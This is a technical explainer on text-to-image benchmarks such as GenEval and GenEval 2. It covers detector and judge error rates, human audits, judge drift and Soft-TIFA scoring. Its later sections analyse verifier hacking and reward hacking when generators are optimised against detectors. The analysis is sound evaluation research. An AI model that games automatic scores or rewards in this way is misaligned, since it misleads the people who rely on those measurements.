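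The gap can grow without harder images, because a verifier with constant error rates underrates generators more as they improve. Suppose GenEval always passed 85% of correct images and 15% of wrong ones, values chosen here to fit the table. It would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 its actual score of 44.8% and Gemini 80.2%, and its scores for the other six generators would be within about three points of the real ones. Constant error rates would explain about 13 points of Gemini's 17.7-point gap, and the other five or so would come from something specific to its images.

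The gap also doesn't show how often GenEval was wrong about individual images. It agreed with people on at most 82.3% of Gemini's images, just below the 83% that Ghosh and colleagues reported in 2023. GenEval may make only slightly more mistakes than it used to, with nearly all of them now lowering the score.

### Rewritten prompts

Many recent generators work better when a language model first expands the prompt. For example, the rewritten version of "a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear" makes the bear beige and the dog a golden retriever, and puts both on a wooden floor. Kamath and colleagues used rewritten prompts published with Bagel, but the annotators judged the images against the original prompts.

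With rewriting, people accepted 95.3% of FLUX.1-dev's images, up from 73.1%. All four of the newest generators reached at least 94.8%, so GenEval has almost no room left to show improvement. Scores with and without rewriting are not comparable, although they often appear in the same table.

Rewriting the prompts widened the gap by an average of 2.5 points for four generators, which is unsurprising because their pass rates rose. It narrowed the gap by about three points for Qwen-Image and Gemini, possibly because some rewritten prompts describe scenes that suit a detector. For example, the rewritten prompt for a green bus and a purple microwave specifies that the objects don't overlap and that their colours are clearly visible.

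GenEval's error rates also differ between generators in these results. The last column gives the smallest and largest possible shares of correct images that GenEval marked as incorrect, calculated from the two counts.

| Generator, with rewriting | People accepted | GenEval accepted | Correct images failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 527 | 440 | 16.5–21.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 535 | 454 | 15.1–18.5% |
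| Bagel | 526 | 476 | 9.5–14.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 524 | 482 | 8.0–13.5% |

GenEval failed more of the correct images from FLUX.1-dev and Gemini than from the other two models. Differences in quality can't explain this, because people accepted nearly the same number of images from all four. Something about the images themselves must matter, such as their style or composition, which partly supports Kamath and colleagues' explanation. But newer models' images aren't always harder for the detector, because FLUX.1-dev is the oldest of the four.

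Among the six generators tested with rewriting, GenEval scores and human scores ranked 7 of the 15 pairs in opposite orders, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.07. The human scores for five of the six were within four points of each other, so some of those reversals mean little. Without rewriting, the generators differed more, and only 3 of 28 pairs were reversed.

### Was GenEval ever well aligned?

Kamath and colleagues describe GenEval as well aligned with human judgment when it came out. For the two oldest generators, they report gaps between GenEval and human judgment of no more than about three points, but the 2023 study had already found gaps of −7 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and −11 for IF-XL. If the gap was already that large in 2023, the average of −11.9 for the newest generators is a much smaller change than it appears from Kamath and colleagues' results alone.

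Stable Diffusion 2.1 is in both studies, and its human pass rate was 57% in one and 42.5% in the other. That difference of 14.5 points is almost as large as the worst gap in the audit. The studies differed in several ways:

| | 2023 study | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Images from each generator | 400, from 100 prompts | 553, from 553 prompts |
| Annotators per image | five | three |
| What they answered | the number, colours and positions of the objects, and a rating from 1 to 4 | whether the image matched the prompt |
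| GenEval's overall score | average of six task scores | share of all images |

The 100 prompts in the earlier sample may have been easier than the full set. The questions could matter too, since a person who reports one apple and calls it red never has to decide whether the whole image is acceptable. But the audit's instructions weren't especially strict. They counted a burger as a sandwich and let "above" refer to position in either the scene or the picture. The averaging method explains little, because giving every prompt equal weight would lower GenEval's 2023 score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 only from 50% to about 48%.

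The change from +2.4 to −17.7 within the audit is still good evidence of drift, because all eight generators had the same prompts and questions. The starting point near zero is much less certain, because false passes and false fails could have cancelled out, as they would with the constant error rates above.

### A second look at 227 failed images

More recently, Mun and colleagues produced images with EPIC and FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a 2026 generator. The images scored 90.0% on GenEval, but GPT-5.5 accepted 190 (83.7%) of the 227 that GenEval rejected.

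| Task | Failed by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two object | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

GenEval had missed a blue carrot in one of the accepted images and counted only two of three apples in another. If GPT-5.5 was right about all 190 and every image that GenEval passed was also correct, EPIC's score should have been about 98%.

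GPT-5.5 also makes errors as a verifier. In the audit of 6,240 images, it counted clover leaflets correctly on valid images only 60% of the time. Nobody rechecked the images that GenEval had passed, so the audit can't detect false passes. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that 83.7% is not GenEval's false-fail rate, because it describes only the images GenEval rejected.

The share of rejections that are mistaken also depends heavily on how many of the images are correct. If a verifier fails 10% of correct images and passes 10% of wrong ones, 10% of its rejections are mistaken when half the images are correct, and 84% are mistaken when 98% of the images are correct. The audit's result is therefore consistent with a detector that is right about most images but has very few real failures left to find. EPIC also uses detectors to choose its images, which may favour images whose objects GenEval's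 detector can recognise.

### Asking questions about the whole prompt or its parts

Most newer benchmarks have replaced the detector with a vision-language model that answers questions. TIFA, one of the early methods, has a language model write N questions with expected answers a_i. With â_i for the vision-language model's answers,

TIFA = (1/N) Σ_i 1[â_i = a_i]

so an image with two right answers out of three gets 0.67. VQAScore asks a single question about the entire prompt and uses the probability the model assigns to "Yes":

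VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}?")

VQAScore keeps the difference between a "Yes" with a probability of 0.55 and one with a probability of 0.99, which TIFA discards. But VQAScore gives one number for the whole prompt, which doesn't show which part of the image is wrong. TIFA does show this if the language model generates a question about every part, which is less likely for long prompts.

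### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues' replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, still fills templates with random words. Its 800 prompts contain three to ten elements each, with 100 prompts of each length. An element is an object, an attribute, a number or a relation. "Two metal toys" has three, and "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. The vocabulary covers 40 objects (half of them from COCO), 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), the numbers from two to seven, six spatial relations, and the verbs "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over".

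The templates also supply one question per element, such as "How many cows are in the image?", so no part of the prompt goes unchecked. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, takes the probability p_i that a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives to each expected answer. It then combines the N probabilities with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean:

AM = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

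The arithmetic mean estimates the share of elements that are correct. The geometric mean is meant to estimate whether the whole prompt is correct, because one low probability lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean.

Suppose the prompt is "three pink pigs" and the image shows four. The model gives 0.95 to the presence of pigs, 0.9 to "pink" and 0.2 to "three".

| Method | Calculation | Score |
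|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 2 right answers out of 3 | 0.67 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | (0.95 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.68 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/3) | 0.56 |
| Product of the probabilities | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Person judging the whole prompt | one element is wrong | 0 |

The product is the probability that all three elements are right, if the answers are independent. The geometric mean is higher unless the product is 0 or 1, or the prompt has only one element. A single mistake also lowers the geometric mean less as prompts get longer. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave the right count a probability of 0.00000008. With every other element at 0.99, that gives a geometric mean of 0.004 on a three-element prompt but 0.19 on a ten-element one, so a clearly wrong image can add about a fifth of a point to the total.

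### How Soft-TIFA compares with people

For GenEval 2, annotators checked each element separately, and an image counted as correct only if every element was correct. They judged images for half of the prompts. Each image had one annotator, after a pilot study in which all three annotators agreed in 91% of cases.

| Generator, without rewriting | Whole prompt correct (people) | Geometric mean | Elements correct (people) | Arithmetic mean |
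|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 33.7 | 40.8 |
| SDXL | 4.3 | 9.1 | 45.3 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 14.0 | 21.3 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 14.3 | 22.8 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 15.3 | 21.1 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| Bagel | 16.0 | 23.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 26.8 | 33.8 | 82.0 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 31.0 | 44.6 | 84.4 | 82.8 |

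GenEval 2 is much harder than GenEval. Even with rewritten prompts, human raters judged that the best model, Qwen-Image, got every element right on only 35.8% of prompts. Gemini got 58% of the three-element prompts right but only 4% of the ten-element ones. If each element had an independent 84.4% chance of being right, Gemini would have gotten 18% of the ten-element prompts right, so either long prompts contain harder elements or the elements make each other harder to draw.

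The arithmetic mean is within two points of the human figure for the six newest generators. The geometric mean is too high for all eight, and for Gemini it is 13.6 points too high. That error isn't much smaller than GenEval's 17.7 points, though in the opposite direction. It also widens Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image from 4.2 points to 10.8. The ranking is more accurate than the scores. Only two pairs are in the wrong order, FLUX.1-dev with each of the two Stable Diffusion 3 models, and people scored those three models within 1.3 points of each other.

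Kamath and colleagues' main evidence for Soft-TIFA is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct image higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 50%.

| Method, using Qwen3-VL | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0 |
| VQAScore | 92.4 |
| TIFA | 91.6 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can do well on it while scoring every generator too high. A high AUROC is also easier to get on these prompts than the 50% baseline suggests. People accept images for short prompts far more often than for long ones, so counting the elements in the prompt would give an AUROC of about 75% for Gemini without using the image. Soft-TIFA is well above that, but it leads VQAScore by only two points. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, VQAScore was slightly ahead, at 91.2 against 90.6.

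Soft-TIFA's clearest weakness is verbs. People accepted 65.0% of the verb elements drawn by the four newest generators, while Soft-TIFA scored them at 31.4%. A researcher who relied on the automatic score would conclude that these generators usually fail to draw actions such as one animal chasing another, even though people judged most of them correct.

### Vision-language models can drift too

Vision-language models can also become outdated, as the detector did. Kamath and colleagues calculated VQAScore with three models from the same family, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each model's scores agreed well with human judgments for generators that existed before its release, but less well for later ones.

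The point at which agreement began to fall depended on the judge's release date. This fits drift better than the possibility that newer generators make subtler mistakes, which would lower agreement for any judge. Only the two older judges could show the effect, because the newest came out after all eight generators.

Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgment fell less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images affect answers about a single element less than answers about the whole prompt, though they accept that Soft-TIFA might also drift over a longer period. They recommend open models as judges, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model and make old scores impossible to reproduce.

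Even replacing one open judge model with another can change scores substantially. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, trained the generator Qwen-Image-2512 with feedback from a vision-language model. They scored it on all 800 GenEval 2 prompts, using both the benchmark's official judge and InternVL3.5-38B, a larger model from another family.

| Qwen-Image-2512 | Official judge | InternVL3.5-38B |
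|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.8 | 48.8 |
| After training | 49.0 | 62.8 |

Changing the judge raised the untrained generator's score by 17.0 points, almost as much as the 17.2 points that training added under the official judge. Training greatly improved the score under both judges, so the comparison between the trained and untrained generators is much more trustworthy than either generator's score.

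### GenEval 2 scores in 2026

The highest scores now come from systems that generate, check and revise images, rather than from a generator alone. *EvoGen-Harness* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and automatically improves the instructions, tools and procedures around it. All scores below are geometric means from Soft-TIFA.

| Generator or system | GenEval 2 score | Source |
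|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 21.2 | Luo and colleagues |
| Z-Image | 30.3 | Luo and colleagues |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 34.2 | Mun and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | 34.8 | Luo and colleagues |
| FLUX.2-dev | 42.1 | Mun and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 | Luo and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2512 after training | 49.0 | Li and colleagues |
| EvoGen-Harness | 70.9 | Luo and colleagues |
| EPIC with FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 71.5 | Mun and colleagues |

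The half-point difference between EPIC and EvoGen-Harness is too small to show which is better. Across random seeds, FLUX.2-Klein-9B's score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on a subset of 240 prompts, which would be about one point on the full 800.

GenEval 2 clearly separates current systems, which GenEval no longer does well, but it is less clear that the differences matter for ordinary requests. EPIC more than doubled its generator's GenEval 2 score, so Mun and colleagues also had 25 volunteers compare EPIC's images with the generator's own on DrawBench, a set of 200 more varied prompts. When asked which image matched the prompt better, the volunteers preferred EPIC's 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half, which was not a statistically significant lead.

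EPIC's 19-point lead over RAISE, another system that checks and revises, also disappeared on different prompts. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader benchmark of 600 prompts with up to ten test points each, including grammar, logical reasoning and artistic style. The judge is either Gemini 2.5 Pro or a specially trained model that others can run themselves. On a version of this test, EPIC scored 83.3% and RAISE 85.2%, again not a significant difference. EPIC seems particularly good at the kind of prompt GenEval 2 contains, especially at numbers.

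*DynT2I-Eval* (2026) continually generates new prompts and updates its ranking from pairwise comparisons. The changing prompts make it harder for developers to tune a generator to the benchmark, but the paper acknowledges that the results still depend on the automatic judge.

### How papers still report GenEval

Papers still use GenEval after the audit. *Prism* (2026), a November paper on models that both interpret and generate images, uses the official script with Mask2Former and CLIP. *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (2026), from the same month, reports GenEval alongside GenEval 2 and two other benchmarks. *PixelUMM* (2026) also uses GenEval but reports results for original and rewritten prompts separately.

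It is reasonable to keep reporting GenEval for continuity, since many older generators have no GenEval 2 score, but some papers infer too much from small differences. *UniSpark* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.83, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for two competitors, and concludes that its model has room to improve in "compositional control". That may be true, but in the audit, the gap between GenEval and human judgment differed by almost nine points between Bagel and Gemini, so a lead of five or six points could come entirely from the detector. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) treats differences of less than one point with caution because each result comes from a single training run. By the audit's figures, that threshold is still far too low for comparing different generators.

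A table in *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists Google's Nano Banana Pro at 0.83 on GenEval, below Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev at 0.87. In the audit, an earlier Google model also scored six points below Qwen-Image on GenEval, but people rated the Google model slightly higher.

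## What happens when a generator is optimised against the detector?

A detector check can help to produce images as well as judge them. It is cheap, automatic and specific, which matters even more here because training a generator can take thousands of batches of images. Developers use detector scores in three ways:

- to pick the best of many finished images;
- to adjust the random noise an image starts from, or the steps that turn it into an image;
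- to retrain the generator by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward.

All three favour images with high scores, and a wrong image that the detector accepts scores as well as a correct one.

### Picking the best of many images

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generate images from many random noises and keep the one a verifier scores highest. They warn that such a search can quickly overfit to the verifier's biases, a problem they call verifier hacking.

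Suppose a verifier passes 5% of wrong images. If a generator produces 20 wrong images for a prompt, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Usually some of the images are correct. With H for the share of correct images, and s and f for the shares of correct and wrong images that pass, the share of passing images that are correct is

sH / (sH + f(1 − H))

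The table uses s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, and assumes that the search picks any image that passes.

| Correct images (H) | One image passes | At least one of 20 passes | Chosen image is correct, if it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 95% | 68% |
| 1% | 6% | 70% | 16% |
| 0% | 5% | 64% | 0% |

Generating more images pushes the automatic score towards 100% but doesn't change the last column, because a passing image is no more likely to be correct. The problem is worst on hard prompts, where people most need a search. The 64% assumes that false passes are independent from image to image. If they all came from one prompt in twenty, on which the verifier accepted everything, the figure would stay at 5% however many images the generator produced.

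Yoo, Russakovsky and Zhu (2025), in *D2D*, tried this kind of selection on counting prompts. The generator SDXL-Turbo produced the right number of objects in about 27% of images on CoCoCount, a set of 200 prompts. When the detector OWLv2 chose the best of 45 images, the figure rose to 54%, according to CountGD, a separate counting model. The other 46% could include prompts with no correct image among the 45, bad choices by OWLv2 and mistakes by CountGD. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), which selects from 195 images, calls verifier hacking a prevalent issue. It found the least hacking with two verifiers, a model trained on human preferences and a vision-language model.

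### Steering the image with a detector

A search can also start before the image is finished. *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* (2025) tries several random continuations at each step, estimates the final image for each, and continues from one that scores well. For counting, the score is the negative sum of squared differences between the requested counts and those from Grounding DINO and the segmentation model SAM. Accuracy on 100 counting prompts was four to six times that of the unguided generator. Accuracy appears to have been measured with the same models, so some of the gain may be overfitting.

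Such a search works by trial and error because a hard count doesn't provide a useful gradient to show how to change the noise. The count changes only when a box crosses the confidence threshold, so a tiny change in the noise usually doesn't affect it.

D2D gets around this by using each box's logit z, the raw value that the sigmoid function σ converts into a confidence. With τ for the threshold on the same scale, it first defines a soft count:

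f = Σ_i σ(β(z_i − τ))

(This f is a count, not the false-pass rate.) Yoo and colleagues set β to 300, which makes each term almost exactly 0 or 1. The soft count is then nearly as flat as the hard one, so they multiply each term by the logit's distance from the threshold. The quantity to minimise is

- with too many objects, L = Σ_i σ(β(z_i − τ)) · (z_i − τ)
- with too few objects, L = Σ_i σ(β(τ − z_i)) · (τ − z_i)

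Suppose the prompt asks for four apples and the detector returns the six boxes below. D2D uses a confidence threshold of 0.2, which is a logit of −1.39.

| Confidence | Logit minus threshold | Adds to f | Adds to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.58 | 1 | 3.58 |
| 0.80 | 2.77 | 1 | 2.77 |
| 0.60 | 1.79 | 1 | 1.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 8.97 |

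Slightly lowering any of the first five logits reduces L by the same amount but leaves f at 5. The gradient of L passes back through the detector and the generator, neither of which changes, to a small network that modifies the starting noise. The process repeats until the soft count reaches four. The box at 0.25 is closest to the 0.2 threshold, so it may well be the first to drop below it. But the formula doesn't require the apple to disappear from the image. Blurring it until its confidence drops below 0.2 would work just as well.

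On CoCoCount, D2D raised SDXL-Turbo's accuracy from 27.4% to 55.6%, with CountGD counting the objects. With f in place of L, accuracy reached only 32.0%. Accuracy remained low for requests of 11 to 20 objects, rising from 2.6% to 9.9%.

### Flow-GRPO

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so the improvement carries over to new prompts without a search. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's detector and rules as the reward. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

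1. Generate a group of 24 images, adding randomness at each step.
2. Give each image i a reward r_i. For counting, this is 1 minus the relative error. For positions and colours, an image gets part of the reward for the right objects and the rest if the position or colour is also right.
3. Calculate how far each image is above or below the group's average: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. Adjust the generator so that images with a positive A_i become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

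The reward only determines how strongly each image counts in the update, so training doesn't need a gradient from the detector. An image that the detector wrongly passes counts as much as a correct image with the same reward.

The training prompts came from GenEval's templates. Liu and colleagues removed any prompts that also appeared in the test, including versions with the two objects in reverse order. In a separate experiment, they trained on 60 object classes and tested on 20 others.

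| Task | Before | After | New objects, before | New objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two object | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The generator also improved on prompts it wasn't trained on, but the gains were smaller further from the training data. For a version trained on two to four objects, accuracy on five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

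On T2I-CompBench++, which has different prompts and checks positions with another detector, the score for two-dimensional relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for numbers rose from 0.593 to 0.675. The texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724. The position result is good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to GenEval's detector. However, both benchmarks give higher scores when objects are clearly apart, so a generator that learned to space objects out would improve on both.

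Outside the counting task, GenEval's official rules allow extra objects, so a generator could also raise its score by filling the picture with books and laptops. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) rescored the original generator and the released trained model with a rule that requires the exact number of every object. The original generator's score fell from 0.65 to 0.52, but the trained model's fell only from 0.94 to 0.92. Training reduced extra objects instead of encouraging them because the released reward is stricter than the benchmark and gives full marks only for exact numbers.

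### What happened to image quality

To keep the generator from drifting too far, Flow-GRPO subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained generator's behaviour differs from the original's. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty and compared the two on DrawBench's varied prompts, using automatic scores including DeQA, which measures distortions and other visible defects, and ImageReward, which predicts human preference.

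| | Original | With KL penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |

The two trained versions have the same GenEval score, but one produces much worse images by every quality measure in the table. This is what Liu and colleagues call reward hacking, where the reward rises at the expense of image quality or variety. The penalty largely prevented reward hacking but slowed training, and they say it still occurred on certain prompts.

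Later results vary. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) reran *Flow-GRPO*'s method and reached 0.967 on GenEval, with a DeQA score of 3.86, somewhat below the original generator's 4.07. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained a different kind of generator without a KL penalty and reached 0.93 on GenEval. On DrawBench, five other automatic scores improved and only the aesthetic score fell slightly, so leaving out the penalty doesn't always cause damage.

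### Images that satisfy the detector but not people

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct examples. Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro with Grounding DINO as the only reward. The detector's scores rose during training, while automatic measures of aesthetics and visual quality fell. The images tended to be simpler and to focus on the requested objects. With this and other rewards, the researchers found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

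They then collected 202 human-labelled pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such defects. Grounding DINO scored the clean image higher in 46 pairs and lower in 13. The other 143 pairs were ties, so in most cases this reward would not train a generator to avoid the defects.

A tie isn't necessarily a detector error. If the prompt asks for a handbag left of a toaster, a misshapen handbag in the right place still meets the request. The detector's score doesn't measure whether the handbag is well formed. There is little evidence of the other kind of exploitation, in which a generator learns to produce wrong counts or positions that the detector accepts. But none of the results above for generators trained on GenEval's rules comes from people checking the images against the prompts, so a rise in false passes could have gone unnoticed.

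### How well the safeguards worked

One safeguard is to score the images with a different detector from the one that guided their generation. In the example with 20 wrong images, a second detector with an independent 5% false-pass rate would reduce the chance of accepting a wrong image from 64% to about 3%. If it passed the same wrong images as the first, the chance would stay at 64%. D2D used OWLv2 for guidance and CountGD, which builds on Grounding DINO, for scoring.

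Yoo and colleagues also had 22 volunteers count the objects in 50 images from each of six methods, without knowing which method had produced them. These are the shares with the right number for four of the methods:

| | People | CountGD | YOLOv9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| SDXL-Turbo with D2D | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| SDXL with Make It Count | 32% | 34% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Counting Guidance | 12% | 24% | 16% |

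People confirmed most of D2D's gain, which suggests that it didn't come mainly from exploiting OWLv2's errors. But with 50 images per method, the 16-point gain is only eight images. CountGD also passed Counting Guidance's images at twice the rate people did, so a separate detector can still overestimate a particular method's accuracy.

Measuring accuracy with a second detector doesn't protect image quality either. D2D mixes its modified noise with the original noise in an 80:20 ratio. Without the original noise, the accuracy measured by CountGD rose from 55.5% to 62.5%, but the images had patchy defects. The researchers looked at the images as well as the counts, so they kept the mixture.

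Mixing in the original noise is one way to limit optimisation. In *ReNO*, a method that adjusts the starting noise using human-preference models, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) stop after at most 50 steps, keep the noise close to its usual distribution and combine several rewards. They deliberately avoid maximising the reward, because the image with the highest reward may be one that exploits the reward models. However, Hong and colleagues found that combining the detector with a human-preference score made training more stable but did not remove the defects.

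They had more success with a separate reward for images without defects, called ArtifactReward. It is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic defects. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. The table shows its effect on realism, as judged by GPT-4o on the WISE benchmark.

| Reward | Smaller Janus-Pro | Larger Janus-Pro |
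|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.630 |

ArtifactReward helped both versions considerably. Training with the detector alone improved the smaller generator's realism by this measure, which complicates the paper's account of a general decline in quality. ArtifactReward is also an automatic judge, so a generator could learn to exploit it too.

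Detectors can also serve as an independent check. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2512 with feedback from a vision-language model. GenEval 2's official judge comes from the same family as that model, so they included GenEval, which uses an object detector, among their tests.

### What a GenEval score means after such training

If a generator was trained on GenEval's rules, its GenEval score measures how well it learned to satisfy those rules on new prompts from the same templates. The score is weaker evidence of how often people would accept the images, because the training also rewards anything that makes the detector more likely to accept an image.

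Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 suggests that this happened. An automatic score is a weighted average of s and f, so it can't be higher than both. In the audit by Kamath and colleagues, GenEval failed at least 9.6% of the correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger version of the generator that Flow-GRPO trained, so s was at most 0.904 for that model. If s was no higher for Flow-GRPO, and f was lower than s, even a generator that never made a mistake would score no more than about 0.90.

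The training has therefore probably raised s, f or both. A higher s could be harmless, since clear and well-separated objects are easier to detect. A higher f would let more wrong images pass. Only human verdicts on the trained generator's images could show how much each contributed.

Training a generator against the detector also makes comparisons with other generators misleading. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports that its model, after 400 GPU hours of training on GenEval, beats GPT-4o by 0.87 to 0.84. But that model was trained on the test's scoring rules, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o was.
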